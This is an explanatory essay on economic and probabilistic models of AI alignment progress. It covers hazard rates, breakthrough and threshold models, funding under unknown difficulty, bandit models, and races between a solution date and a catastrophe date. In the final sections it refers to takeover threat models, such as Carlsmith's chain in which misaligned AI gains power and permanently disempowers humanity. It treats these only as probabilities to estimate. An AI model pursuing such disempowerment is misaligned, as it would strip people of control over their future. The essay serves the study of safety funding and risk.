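# Modelling AI alignment progress: does safety investment raise the odds of a solution?

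## Alignment, safety investment and the mathematics of chance events

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of AI regulation, gives the usual reason for concern, which is that as AI systems grow more capable, they become more likely to pursue goals nobody intended and harder to control. In most models of the subject, "catastrophe" means an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

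People use "solving" alignment to mean either eliminating the risk from misaligned AI or, more loosely, reducing it below a stated level that people are prepared to tolerate. A method that cuts the risk to one percent fails the strict standard but may well meet the looser one.

Safety investment is the resources people give up to make AI safer. These can be money, researchers' working hours, computing power (compute), or time, as when a developer delays a system so that safety work can continue. The work includes alignment research, interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) and testing. The priorities in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also include assessing the risk of losing control of AI and verifying that a system works as specified.

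*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) starts from an illustrative lab that puts 50 percent of its compute into building stronger models, 45 percent into serving customers and 5 percent into safety. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to spend 20 percent of the compute it had then secured on aligning superintelligence over four years, but it disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024. Bengio and colleagues asked in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Such shares are hard to audit because legitimate safety research can also make AI more capable. In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, Kapelko (2026) proposes taxing cooperation between AI labs and spending the proceeds on alignment, but warns that the fund would do more harm than good if enough of the money ended up advancing capabilities.

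Anyone deciding how much to invest in safety research wants to know how much protection a given sum buys. A short delay in AI development provides a lot of protection if the research is productive, but the same protection can take years if it is not. Gan notes that nobody has measured this productivity. A formal model can show what follows from a guess at it, and which guesses matter most, but it cannot tell us which guess is right.

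### Hazard rates

Most of these models borrow their mathematics from the study of random arrivals. If taxis pass a street corner at random, one every ten minutes on average, their arrivals can be modelled as a Poisson process. In a Poisson process, arrivals come one at a time at a steady average rate, and the number in one period does not affect the number in the next. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. For the first taxi it is 0.1 per minute, and it stays at 0.1 however long someone has already waited, a property called memorylessness.

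If taxis arrive at random, on average one every ten minutes, the chance that at least one comes within ten minutes is about 63 percent. It is easier to calculate the chance that none comes and subtract it from 100 percent. If we divide the ten minutes into one-minute slices, each has a chance of about 0.9 of passing without a taxi, so the chance that all ten do is about 0.9 to the tenth power, or 35 percent. With a hundred slices, the result is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or 36.6 percent. As the slices shrink, the result approaches e^(−1), or about 36.8 percent, where e is a constant of about 2.718.

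The same steps work when the rate changes along the way. Add up the hazard rate over the whole period and call the total H, the cumulative hazard. The chance of no event is then e^(−H), and the chance that the event happens is

P = 1 − e^(−H).

H is the expected number of arrivals if arrivals could keep coming, so unlike a probability it can exceed one. Doubling the rate doubles H but does not double the chance of at least one arrival. At H = 1 that chance is 63 percent. A second unit of hazard matters only in the 37 percent of cases with no arrival yet, and it produces an arrival in 63 percent of those. This adds 23 points, bringing the chance at H = 2 to 86 percent.

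| Cumulative hazard H | Chance of the event | Chance if H doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 11% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 63% |
| 1 | 63% | 86% |
| 1.386 | 75% | 94% |
| 2 | 86% | 98% |

The first row is Gan's example of a hazard of 0.01 a month lasting a year. At that low level, doubling the hazard nearly doubles the chance. The 75 percent row matches a figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the chance of catastrophe if AI develops at full speed from automated coding to systems that outclass top human experts. That figure is a judgment, and it is high compared with the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites, which report medians of 5 to 10 percent, equivalent to an H of about 0.05 to 0.1.

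### Research as a random arrival

Economists applied this mathematics to inventions around 1980. In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), identical firms compete for a prize that goes to whichever finishes first. Each firm spends a sum x at the outset, and its completion date is random, with hazard rate h(x). Spending more raises the rate, perhaps steeply at first, but eventually with diminishing returns. Because completion dates are random, a firm that spends heavily can still lose to one that spends little.

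The firms' rates add up. If five firms each have a hazard rate of 0.04 a year, the first success arrives at a rate of 0.2 a year, and the average wait is five years. The actual wait varies widely around that average. Half the time success comes within three and a half years, and about one time in seven it takes more than ten. More effort in this kind of model raises the arrival rate, but it doesn't determine when success will come.

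Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, kept Loury's assumption that success arrives at random but changed how firms pay for research. Their firms pay a running cost that stops as soon as anyone succeeds. This change reversed one of Loury's main results, that each firm invests less when it faces more rivals. In Lee and Wilde's model, each firm invests more. Conclusions about who will spend what can evidently depend on a detail of how costs are modelled, and the AI models deserve the same suspicion. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, found that competition in research raises the level of innovation, possibly past the point that is best for society.

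Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, lets firms adjust their effort over time. Knowledge accumulates predictably, but the date of success is "influenced, but not determined" by investment. The probability that a firm has succeeded by the time it has accumulated knowledge z is 1 − e^(−λz), where λ measures how much each unit of knowledge helps. Its hazard rate at any moment is λ times the speed at which it is learning. Doubling that speed doubles the hazard rate but quadruples the monthly cost, so a crash programme is an expensive way to raise the chance of success.

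The weak point of these models is that they are memoryless. As Doraszelski (2003) objects, the knowledge that firms gained from past research is irrelevant to their current efforts. A team with nine fruitless years behind it has the same chance of success next month as a newcomer working equally hard. Reinganum partly defends the exponential form on the grounds that it can represent near-total ignorance, in which each new piece of knowledge is as likely as any other to bring success. That is a reasonable description of a field where nobody knows what a solution looks like, but it fits badly where researchers build on earlier results. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a firm's hazard rate depends instead on the total time it has spent on research.

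### Three ways to model alignment progress

Models of alignment progress differ mainly in their definition of progress. In a breakthrough model, alignment is solved at a random time, and safety investment raises the hazard rate of that event. In a threshold model, AI is safe if safety progress reaches a required level and poses a risk otherwise. In a gradual model, safety work lowers the risk by degrees, with no single moment at which alignment is solved. The choice of model greatly affects the estimated benefit of the last dollar in a safety budget.

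**Breakthrough.** *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) applies the older form to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every cognitive task a human can. Developers invest in safety only by delaying deployment for a time τ while they do safety research. The probability that the system is then perfectly aligned, the strict sense of "solved", is 1 − e^(−λτ). This probability is zero with no research and approaches certainty only as the research goes on forever.

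Kapelko includes safety funding by setting λ = λ₀ + αR, where λ₀ is a base rate, R is the accumulated safety fund and α is the fund's effectiveness. Because λ grows with the fund, the correct total, H, is found by adding up the rate year by year. If λ rises evenly from 0.05 to 0.15 a year over a decade, H = 1 and the chance of a solution is 63 percent. Applying the final rate to all ten years would give 78 percent, which is too high because it counts funding before it arrives.

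Suppose each $1 billion a year of safety spending adds 0.05 a year to the rate at which a solution arrives, and ten years remain. The first billion a year gives a 39 percent chance of a solution. The second adds 24 percentage points, the third 14 and the fourth 9. Each billion raises the arrival rate by the same amount but adds less to the chance of a solution, because it is increasingly likely that one would have arrived anyway. These probabilities assume that a solution exists. If that is in doubt, each must be multiplied by q, the probability that one does.

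In the 2025 essay *Paths and Waystations in AI Safety*, Carlsmith describes a developer with a capability frontier (the most powerful AI it has built so far) and a safety range (the most powerful AI it could build safely). The developer's task is to keep the frontier inside the range. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses the same picture to argue that racing leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability.

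*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models the hazard rate of disaster as zero while the frontier is at or below a safety threshold and positive once it moves above. As the gap widens, the hazard stays the same or rises. The threshold rises at a fixed speed, so a developer who has overshot can pause and let safety catch up. If the gap is 2 units and safety advances by half a unit a year, the pause lasts four years, and the danger continues throughout.

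Suppose dangerous AI arrives in five years and requires 100 units of safety progress, and each $1 billion spent produces 10 units. A budget of $1.8 billion a year produces 90 units in that time, which is not enough. A budget of $2 billion a year produces exactly 100, and raising it to $3 billion adds no benefit. If all that matters is whether the work reaches 100 units, an extra dollar matters only if it brings the total up to that threshold.

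Real decisions are less all-or-nothing, because nobody knows where the threshold is. If the requirement is equally likely to lie anywhere between 50 and 150 units, each extra unit in that range adds one percentage point to the chance of being safe. Carlsmith also concedes that safe deployment is a matter of degree, and suggests setting the threshold at a tolerable probability of failure, which is the looser sense of solved alignment.

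In Gan's model, research gradually builds a stock of safety knowledge, S, which multiplies the hazard rate of catastrophe by e^(−S), so adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard. In the 75 percent scenario, if the knowledge is in place from the beginning, one halving lowers the probability of catastrophe to 50 percent, a second to 29, a third to 16 and a fourth to 8. The probability never reaches zero, so only the looser sense of "solved" can apply. Reaching a tolerable level of, say, 5 percent would take nearly five halvings.

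The benefit of additional safety spending depends on how large the danger already is. When the danger is overwhelming, early progress barely changes the outcome. Halving the cumulative hazard H from 8 to 4 lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 99.97 to 98 percent. Halving it again, from 4 to 2, lowers the probability by 12 percentage points, and the next halving lowers it by 23. A small addition to knowledge does the most good when H is near 1, and after that the gains shrink. So a funder who sees no effect from the first few years of spending cannot conclude that the spending was wasted. Each further gain in knowledge also takes more compute. In Gan's scenario, some learning happens without dedicated compute and the rest has diminishing returns, so a lab that raises its safety share from 5 percent of compute to all of it learns only 2.7 times as fast.

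### A solution and a catastrophe are different events

The formula 1 − e^(−H) has opposite meanings in different papers. Tan and Kapelko use it for the probability that alignment gets solved, but Gan uses it for the probability of catastrophe, so a large H is good in the first case and bad in the second. Tan and Kapelko also write λ for the rate at which safety research succeeds, while Gan, and Fudenberg and Koh, write λ for the rate at which disaster strikes. Safety spending therefore raises λ in Kapelko's model, while safety research lowers it in Gan's.

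Failing to solve alignment is not the same as suffering a catastrophe. Tan assumes that ruin follows if a system is not aligned when it is deployed, but Fudenberg and Koh allow for luck, so a developer can run ahead of the safety threshold for years and survive. At a hazard of 0.05 a year, four years of exposure carry an 18 percent chance of disaster. The order of the two events also matters. A 63 percent chance of solving alignment within ten years is little evidence of safety unless one also knows how likely a catastrophe is to come first.

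## Research on a problem of unknown difficulty

A threshold model needs an estimate of how much research is enough, and for alignment nobody can estimate that to within a factor of ten. The AI researcher Chris Olah charted opinions on how hard it is to align superintelligent AI, using a scale that runs from the steam engine through the Apollo programme to P versus NP, an unsolved problem in theoretical computer science. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at the AI company Anthropic, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that the evidence so far does little to rule out alignment being as hard as the Apollo programme. A more pessimistic reply, *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, argues that we could fail even at the easy end of the scale unless governments and developers take the risk more seriously.

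These opinions imply amounts of required effort that differ by orders of magnitude. In 2014 and 2015, Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out what not knowing a problem's difficulty implies for deciding whether to fund research on it.

### Equal chances for each doubling

In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Cotton-Barratt assumes that a problem has a fixed difficulty D, measured in resources. Spending D solves it completely, and spending less achieves nothing. For alignment, D could be the resources needed to eliminate the risk, or the equal or smaller amount needed to reduce it to a tolerable level.

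Suppose D lies somewhere between $1 million and $1 trillion. That range contains six factors of ten, and a funder with no idea where D falls might give each of them the same one-in-six chance. Spreading belief evenly over dollars instead would put 90 percent of it above $100 billion, which is a strong opinion about the problem and hardly ignorance. If x is the bottom of the range and y the top, the chance that a total of z dollars is enough is

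P = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x),

where ln is the natural logarithm. A total of $10 million gives a 17 percent chance of success, $1 billion gives 50 percent and $100 billion gives 83 percent. About twenty doublings separate $1 million from $1 trillion, so each doubling adds about 5 percentage points, wherever in the range it starts.

Each further 5 points costs more than the last. Raising total spending from $10 million to $20 million costs $10 million, while raising it from $10 billion to $20 billion costs a thousand times as much. An extra dollar adds 1/(z × ln(y/x)) to the chance of success, so its effect is inversely proportional to z, the total already spent. If that total grows by 10 percent a year, the chance of having a solution rises by a steady 0.7 percentage points a year.

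Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, used this result to ask whether safety researchers should prepare for AI that comes within two decades or in the five decades after that. Most people at the time thought the later period much more likely. But if AI comes in the earlier period, fewer people will have worked on safety by then, so an extra year of work makes more difference.

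Researchers at the institute gave rough estimates, and their median answers were that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, that present-day work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that the late scenario would eventually receive ten times as much work. Multiplying the three makes work on the early scenario about 3.3 times as valuable as work on the late one. A second calculation assumed that safety work attracts more safety work, so that a 1 percent boost today is still a 1 percent boost at the deadline. The result then depends on how much work each scenario has already received, not on the size of the future field. The median for that ratio was 3 in favour of the early scenario, and 0.22 × 3 is 0.66, which makes work on the late scenario about 1.5 times as valuable.

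Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two calculations and noted that swapping one person's estimates for another's could reverse the answer. The 0.22 is also out of date. If someone now considers early arrival as likely as late arrival and keeps the other medians, the ratios become 15 and 3, and both calculations favour the early scenario.

### A hidden threshold and a chance event

If D is $40 billion, the problem will remain unsolved after $39 billion of spending and be solved with the next billion. But to a funder who doesn't know D, the chance of success rises smoothly with spending. For planning purposes, a fixed but unknown threshold can therefore look the same as a breakthrough that happens at random.

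The two models can even give exactly the same probabilities. In a breakthrough model where each $1 billion adds 0.05 to the cumulative hazard, spending z billion dollars gives a 1 − e^(−0.05z) chance of a solution. A fixed-threshold model gives the same formula if the funder's belief about the threshold D follows an exponential distribution with a mean of $20 billion. In both models, spending $10 billion gives a 39 percent chance of a solution.

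Cotton-Barratt also considers the Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit and which Fallenstein and Mennen had proposed for the difficulty of building general-purpose AI. After z dollars without success, the next dollar has a chance α/z of solving the problem, where a higher α means that very large difficulties are less likely. If α is 0.5 and cumulative spending grows at a continuous rate of 20 percent a year, the hazard rate is a constant 0.1 a year, as in the simplest breakthrough model. Here, however, the hazard rate stays constant only if budgets keep growing, and it falls if the budget is flat.

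The two models give different results once the funder knows something about D. If D is known to be $10 billion, a total of $9 billion has no chance of solving the problem, and adding a tenth billion solves it. In the breakthrough model above, $9 billion gives a 36 percent chance of success and the tenth billion adds 3 percentage points. A funder close to a known threshold should therefore keep spending until they reach it, and one who cannot reach it should spend the money elsewhere.

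Visible progress matters for the same reason. Cotton-Barratt points out that nobody expects an extra $100 to deliver fusion power today, because we can see that the solution is not that close. A model with a memoryless hazard cannot account for that kind of evidence. The models also treat duplicated work differently. If two laboratories secretly repeat the same research, a breakthrough model gives them two independent chances of success, whereas in a model with a fixed threshold, both fail if both stop short of it.

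### If there may be no solution

An exponential or Pareto belief about D implies that enough spending will solve the problem eventually. Some researchers argue that alignment, at least in the strict sense, is impossible. Multiplying the breakthrough formula by q, the solvability probability, gives the chance of having found a solution by time t:

P(t) = q(1 − e^(−λt)).

With q = 0.7 and λ = 0.1 per year, ten years of research give a 44 percent chance of a solution. Doubling λ raises this to 61 percent. No amount of spending can raise the chance above 70 percent, because in the other 30 percent of cases the problem has no solution.

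Failure carries information about q. Imagine 1,000 worlds that look alike to the funder, of which 700 have a solution and 300 do not. At λ = 0.1, researchers in about 442 worlds succeed within ten years. Of the 558 worlds still without a solution, 258 have one waiting to be found. A funder who has seen ten years of failure should therefore lower q from 70 percent to 46 percent. At λ = 0.2, only 95 of the 395 unsuccessful worlds have a solution, and q falls to 24 percent. In general, after a cumulative hazard of H without success,

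new q = q e^(−H) / (q e^(−H) + 1 − q).

| Cumulative hazard H | Chance of a solution by then | Belief in solvability if there is none yet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 59% |
| 1 | 44% | 46% |
| 2 | 61% | 24% |
| 3 | 67% | 10% |

So failure after a large effort is worse news than failure after a small one. In the smaller programme, the funder's estimate of the hazard rate, q times λ, starts at 7 percent a year and drops to 4.6 percent after ten years without success. In the larger programme, which has twice the hazard rate, the estimate starts at 14 percent and drops to 4.8 percent. By then the larger programme has lost nearly all its advantage in yearly odds, though it has also settled the question faster.

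If a solution certainly exists and belief about its cost is spread evenly up to a limit of $1 trillion, failure raises the chance that the next doubling of spending will succeed. That chance is 5 percent at the outset, 10 percent after $1 billion without success and 30 percent after $100 billion. Most of the increase comes from assuming that $1 trillion is certain to be enough. With q = 0.7 instead of 1, the three figures are 3.5, 5.4 and 8.4 percent. All of this updating also assumes that researchers would recognise a solution if they found one.

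### When to stop trying

Economists use "bandit" models, named after slot machines, to study the decision to persist or give up. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) models several players who face the same choice between a safe activity with a known return and a risky one that might be worthless. The paper's examples are health authorities trying a new drug and oil companies exploring a new site. The risky activity is either good for every player, producing payoffs at random times, or bad for every player, producing none. All players see each other's results, so the first payoff proves to everyone that the activity is good.

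While nothing happens, everyone grows more pessimistic. If K players are experimenting, their shared belief q that the activity is good changes at the rate

dq/dt = −Kλq(1 − q).

With one player and λ = 0.1, this gives the fall in q from 70 to 46 percent in ten years. Keller and colleagues show that a lone player should stop for good when q falls to a cut-off that depends on λ, the player's patience and the two returns. If a good risky activity earns five times the safe return on average, a player who cares only about the present stops when q reaches 20 percent. A player who discounts the future at 5 percent a year should continue until q reaches 7.7 percent, because a success would reveal a source of income for years.

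Five players who cooperate should continue until the probability falls to 2.2 percent, since all five benefit from what any of them learns. Starting from 70 percent, they would spend about 46 player-years on fruitless effort before quitting, compared with 33 for a lone player. But if the players are self-interested and all follow the same strategy, the total is 33 player-years regardless of how many there are, because each would rather wait for the others to experiment. Keller and colleagues find that players who take turns, in ever smaller steps, can come close to the efficient total, but they get there too slowly.

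If alignment results are public and every AI developer can use them, each developer has an incentive to wait for others' results, so adding one with a safety team may add less research than one would expect from its budget. This incentive is weaker where developers keep their results private or where their research applies mainly to their own systems. The players in this model also lose only time and money by delaying.

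### Bad approaches and hard problems

The updating formula treats all failed research alike, yet a failure may result from a bad approach and provide little evidence about the problem. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, models the validity of an approach separately from the difficulty of the problem. A researcher spends resources to think up a new approach, which has a fixed probability of being valid and can never work if it isn't. The problem is either easy or hard, and a valid approach leads to success at a higher rate if it is easy. The researcher observes only whether they have succeeded.

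When the difficulty is known, the researcher's best plan is to work on one approach for a fixed time and then abandon it for good. Wu proves that when the difficulty is unknown, it is best to alternate between trying new approaches and returning to old ones.

In one of Wu's numerical examples, each approach has a 75 percent chance of being valid, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. The researcher works on approach A for 1.06 units of time without success, which lowers the chance that A is valid to 41 percent and raises the chance that the problem is hard to 60 percent. The researcher then spends another 1.06 units on approach B, also without success, and the chance of a hard problem rises to 69 percent. Failure is weaker evidence against an approach if the problem is hard, so the chance that A is valid rises again, to 43 percent. Starting a third approach has also become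 less attractive, so the researcher splits a further 0.13 units between A and B before moving on to C. The researcher should spend longer on each approach as failures accumulate.

The advice about giving up depends on whether "hard" means slow or impossible. If hard problems are slow, the researcher should never stop generating approaches. After a very long time without success, the most likely explanation is that every approach so far was flawed, and work on a flawed approach provides no evidence about the problem's difficulty. The researcher's belief about the difficulty therefore gradually returns to its initial value, and since the problem was worth starting with that belief, a new approach is worth trying. If hard problems are impossible, the researcher should stop generating approaches after some maximum number.

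The simple formula, which lowers q from 70 to 46 percent, overstates the fall when most of the effort has gone into one idea. Suppose that, if alignment is solvable, any one approach has a one-in-five chance of being valid. Exhausting one approach, even over decades, then lowers q only from 70 to 65 percent, while exhausting five lowers it to 43 percent. A funder trying to learn whether alignment is solvable should therefore count the different ideas that researchers have tested thoroughly, as well as the years and dollars spent.

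Funding may also support the wrong mix of work. Wu considers an investor who cannot see what an entrepreneur is working on and can only offer a share of the proceeds from success. The entrepreneur bears the whole cost of finding new approaches but keeps only part of the reward, and so stays with old ones too long. When the difficulty is known, the investor does best to offer a larger share for early success. If the problem may be impossible, it can be better to offer more for late success, to keep a discouraged entrepreneur exploring. Grants for safety research rarely offer a share of profits, but researchers who bear the risk of changing direction have a similar reason to stay with their current approach.

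### How far to trust the logarithm

One objection to an even spread over orders of magnitude is that nobody really holds such a belief, since it has sharp edges and a funder usually knows something about the difficulty. Cotton-Barratt concedes that the spread is never exactly right but defends it as a workable approximation when a funder knows very little. The suggested test is whether any tenfold range of difficulty deserves more than a 30 percent chance. If one does, the funder knows too much to use the approximation safely.

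It also fails when there is a floor or a ceiling on the cost. A project might need $1 billion of routine testing whatever else it needs, so the first few doublings from $1 million would not raise its chance of success. Or a slow but reliable method might exist at a known price, and the chance of success would jump when spending reached that price. Alignment could have such a floor if any acceptable solution required expensive trials on the most capable systems.

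The assumption that a problem is either solved or not is harder to defend for a whole field. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues that a field made up of many separate problems should follow the same logarithmic curve. Cotton-Barratt explains in a companion essay that if the problems range in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, each doubling of resources brings a similar number of new ones within reach. The logarithm then describes the field's actual progress as well as a funder's expectations.

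Some evidence supports logarithmic returns. Nicholas Rescher observed in 1978 that the number of first-rate scientific discoveries grew linearly while resources grew exponentially, which is what such returns would produce. Approvals of new drugs in the United States show the same pattern, although Cotton-Barratt warns that it may partly have other causes. Roland Wagner-Döbler found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the square root of the total number of contributors in young fields, but only with its logarithm in mature ones. Under a square-root rule, doubling resources raises cumulative progress by 41 percent, however far along the field is. If alignment research still behaves like a young field, extra funding produces more progress than a logarithmic rule implies. Counting contributors is a crude way to measure progress, though.

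A field can also make steady progress without making AI any safer. Cotton-Barratt notes that one sub-question may hold nearly all the difficulty. Solving the others would then help very little. A gradual model suits alignment if each result removes some of the danger, but the all-or-nothing assumption is more accurate if a single unsolved part is enough to cause a catastrophe.

Another mistake is to replace the whole range with a best guess, as *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (finm, 2024) warns. Say the best guess for D is $10 billion, the world will spend $8 billion, and a group of donors can add $3 billion. Taken at face value, these figures mean the donors turn certain failure into certain success. But if D could be anywhere from $1 million to $1 trillion, their money adds only 2.3 percentage points to the chance of success. Even if they can narrow the range to between $1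 billion and $100 billion, it adds only 7. Point estimates can also make funding look less useful than it is. With a best guess of $50 billion, the same $3 billion looks useless, but it still adds 2.3 points over the wide range.

A 50 percent chance of success can describe very different situations. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) contrasts a council vote that could go either way with one that the mayor has already secretly decided. An outsider might put both at 50 percent, but lobbying is much more useful in the open vote. In the model, a unit of effort multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor. If the factor is 1.5 and the true chance is 50 percent, a unit of effort raises the chance to 60 percent. If the true chance is equally likely to be 1 percent or 99 percent, the same effort adds only 0.4 percentage points on average.

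For a given average chance of success, uncertainty about the true chance lowers the expected effect of a small effort. Forethought applied this to humanity's chance of reaching a very good future and found that uncertainty reduced the expected effect by about 60 percent. The reduction was smaller for humanity's chance of survival. These numbers rest on Forethought's guesses, and the model assumes that effort shifts the odds equally well whether the problem is easy or hopeless. Still, a funder who gives alignment a 50 percent chance of being solved should ask whether that means the problem could go either way or is equally likely to be easy or hopeless.

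The difficulty of a problem affects the return on research less than it first appears. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt (2014) works through the case of nuclear fusion, guessing that the world spends $5 billion a year on it, that success would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50 percent chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times its present level. The return on an extra dollar is then the annual benefit divided by annual spending, times 0.5, divided by ln(100), or about $22. If the same chance of success requires 10,000 times the present total instead of 100, the return falls only to about $11, because the logarithm doubles.

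*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* defines tractability as the expected share of a problem that a doubling of resources would solve, and takes 10 percent as typical. A problem ten times more tractable than that would be solved by a single doubling, and few such problems remain. One ten times less tractable would need a thousandfold increase in resources for a 10 percent chance of being solved, which is pessimistic even for very hard problems. Most problems therefore lie within a factor of ten of the typical one.

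The exceptions are problems with returns far from logarithmic, problems with no solution, and problems that nobody knows how to attack, such as teleportation. Alignment might be one of them. The fusion calculation also counts only the benefit of succeeding earlier, and a fusion reactor that arrives ten years late is still useful, whereas an alignment method that arrives after a catastrophe is not. But the calculation does show that doubt about whether a problem can be solved matters more to a funder than doubt about how hard it is, since halving the chance that fusion ever works reduces the return by as much as making it a hundred times harder.

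## A solution date racing a catastrophe date

Some models give alignment a date of its own and ask whether it comes before the date of catastrophe.

### Two constant rates

Suppose a solution arrives at a constant hazard rate a, catastrophe arrives at a constant hazard rate b, and whichever comes first settles the matter. "Solved" has to mean that the risk is zero, since otherwise a catastrophe could still follow the solution. In any short interval, the chance of a solution is proportional to a and the chance of catastrophe to b. So when one of them finally happens, it is the solution with probability

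a / (a + b).

If the solution rate a is 4 percent a year and the catastrophe rate b is 2 percent, the solution comes first 67 percent of the time. Doubling a raises this to 80 percent, and doubling it again to 89 percent. The odds double each time, from 2:1 to 4:1 and then to 8:1, but each doubling adds fewer percentage points. Halving b instead of doubling a also gives 80 percent, because only the ratio of the two rates matters.

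These figures cover all future time. The chance that the solution comes first, and within T years, is a/(a + b) × (1 − e^(−(a+b)T)). Replacing the numerator a with b gives the chance that the catastrophe comes first within the same period.

| Solution rate, catastrophe rate (per year) | Solution first, eventually | Solution first, within ten years | Catastrophe first, within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
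| 4%, 2% | 67% | 30% | 15% |
| 8%, 2% | 80% | 51% | 13% |
| 4%, 1% | 80% | 31% | 8% |
| 2%, 1% | 67% | 17% | 9% |

Doubling the speed of research and halving the danger lower the chance of catastrophe equally in the long run. Over ten years, though, halving the danger lowers it by 7 percentage points and doubling the speed of research by only about 2, because research protects nobody until it succeeds, while reducing the danger helps from the first day.

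The slowdown in the last row halves both rates, which postpones catastrophe without changing the eventual odds. Pacing, which means deliberately slowing the most advanced AI so that safety work can keep up, improves those odds only if it slows the danger more than it slows the research. Herd and cousin_it (2026) debate the choice between raising a and lowering b in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* They started from different positions and converged a good deal.

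If the probability q that the problem is solvable is 70 percent, the long-run figures of 67 and 80 percent fall to 47 and 56 percent. Assuming a constant b is harsh, because it makes catastrophe eventually certain in the worlds without a solution.

### Guessing the date of a solution

In the summer of 2022, fourteen people met in London to discuss AI safety and drew their expected dates for AGI on a whiteboard. Very few had worked out when they expected alignment to be solved. The latest guess among those who had was 2037.

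A calculation that grew out of the meeting modelled the solution date as a bell curve centred on 2037, with a standard deviation of ten years. It drew random dates from this curve and from a forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus for "weak" AGI, a fairly modest standard of general intelligence. The solution came first in 59 percent of the draws.

The next step was to adjust existing estimates of the risk. If F(t) is the chance that alignment has been solved by year t, the risk from AGI that arrives in that year is

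D × (1 − s × F(t)).

Here D is the risk before the adjustment, 28.7 percent, which is the average of 24 people's estimates. The factor s is the chance that a solution leads to a good outcome, which the authors put at 90 percent. The risk would then be 25 percent for AGI in 2027, 16 percent for AGI in 2037 and 7 percent for AGI in 2047. It never falls below 2.9 percent, because a solution has a one in ten chance of failing.

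The authors offered the bell curve only as an illustration, and D is no more reliable. The individual estimates ranged from 0.00002 percent to 90 percent and were not all estimates of the same thing. One researcher complained that a 30 percent figure on the list referred to a specific scenario involving one training method. The authors also conceded that many such estimates already assume that people are working on safety. Multiplying them by the chance that no solution has arrived therefore counts some of that research twice.

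They called the meaning of "solved" a very open question and suggested leaving it to a panel of fifteen recognised experts. A method would pass if the panel, on average, thought advanced AI built with it was at least 75, 85 or 95 percent likely to increase human flourishing, assuming nobody misused it. This is the looser sense of solved alignment, and the chosen threshold sets the tolerable level of risk. The solution date also becomes the date the experts are persuaded, which could be too early or too late.

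### Carlsmith's estimate as a race

In 2021 Joseph Carlsmith estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 by multiplying six probabilities. Roughly, they are the chances that

- advanced AI is built,
- people have strong incentives to use it,
- aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive,
- misaligned systems gain the power to do great damage,
- the damage grows until humanity is permanently disempowered, and
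- this amounts to an existential catastrophe.

The product was about 5 percent, which Carlsmith later raised to about 10. In such a chain, if alignment is hard when AI is first built, it stays hard, so the chain can't represent a solution that arrives partway along it.

An entry in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy rebuilt this chain as a simulated race between three processes. The first is an out-of-control AI passing through Carlsmith's steps. The second is an unrelated disaster, such as a nuclear war, a pandemic or a permanent totalitarian state. The third is alignment, defined as a solution that reduces the risk to zero. Each step has a fixed probability, but the time it takes is drawn at random from dates people gave in a survey. The simulation runs the race thousands of times and records which process finishes first.

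The 2022 survey had 42 respondents, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert, according to Bates in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. Their median date for catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how the question was worded, and their median date for solving alignment was 2060. Comparing only these medians suggests that the solution would come a few years too late.

That conclusion leaves out the uncertainty in both dates. Suppose the catastrophe date follows a bell curve centred on 2055 and the solution date follows one centred on 2060. If each has a standard deviation of two years, the solution comes first only 4 percent of the time. With a standard deviation of fifteen years, it comes first 41 percent of the time. Greater uncertainty moves the odds closer to even, so it helps only when the solution is expected after the catastrophe. Someone who expected the solution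 in 2050 and catastrophe in 2055, with the same fifteen-year standard deviation, should give the solution only a 59 percent chance of coming first.

About a fifth of survey respondents expected alignment to be solved strictly before a catastrophe, although only one expected it before AI was invented. Replacing the chain with the race lowered the estimated risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe from 9.8 to 6.7 percent, a fall of about a third. Part of this fall isn't an improvement, because in some runs a war or a totalitarian state came first. Moving the date of AI's invention from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk. Each year of delay raised the chance of a good future by about 0.1 percentage points, though the modeller had little confidence in this figure.

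The fall of a third is more informative than either percentage, because estimates of the starting risk vary so widely. In Bates's essay, the average survey answers for each step multiply to 18.7 percent for out-of-control AI, nearly twice the 9.8 percent used in the race. Respondents asked directly for the overall risk gave an average of 23.2 percent. Bates prefers a figure of 1.6 percent, calculated from the same survey by a method that keeps the full spread of opinion about each step. When several uncertain probabilities are multiplied, one very low value makes the product low, so low-risk combinations are common.

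Changing a model's structure can also raise the estimated risk. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, criticises "linear" models of AI risk and examines one in which humanity survives if any of several layers of protection holds. Grossi argues that someone with no reason to favour any particular probability should estimate a higher risk than first appears, because of how the layers relate to one another.

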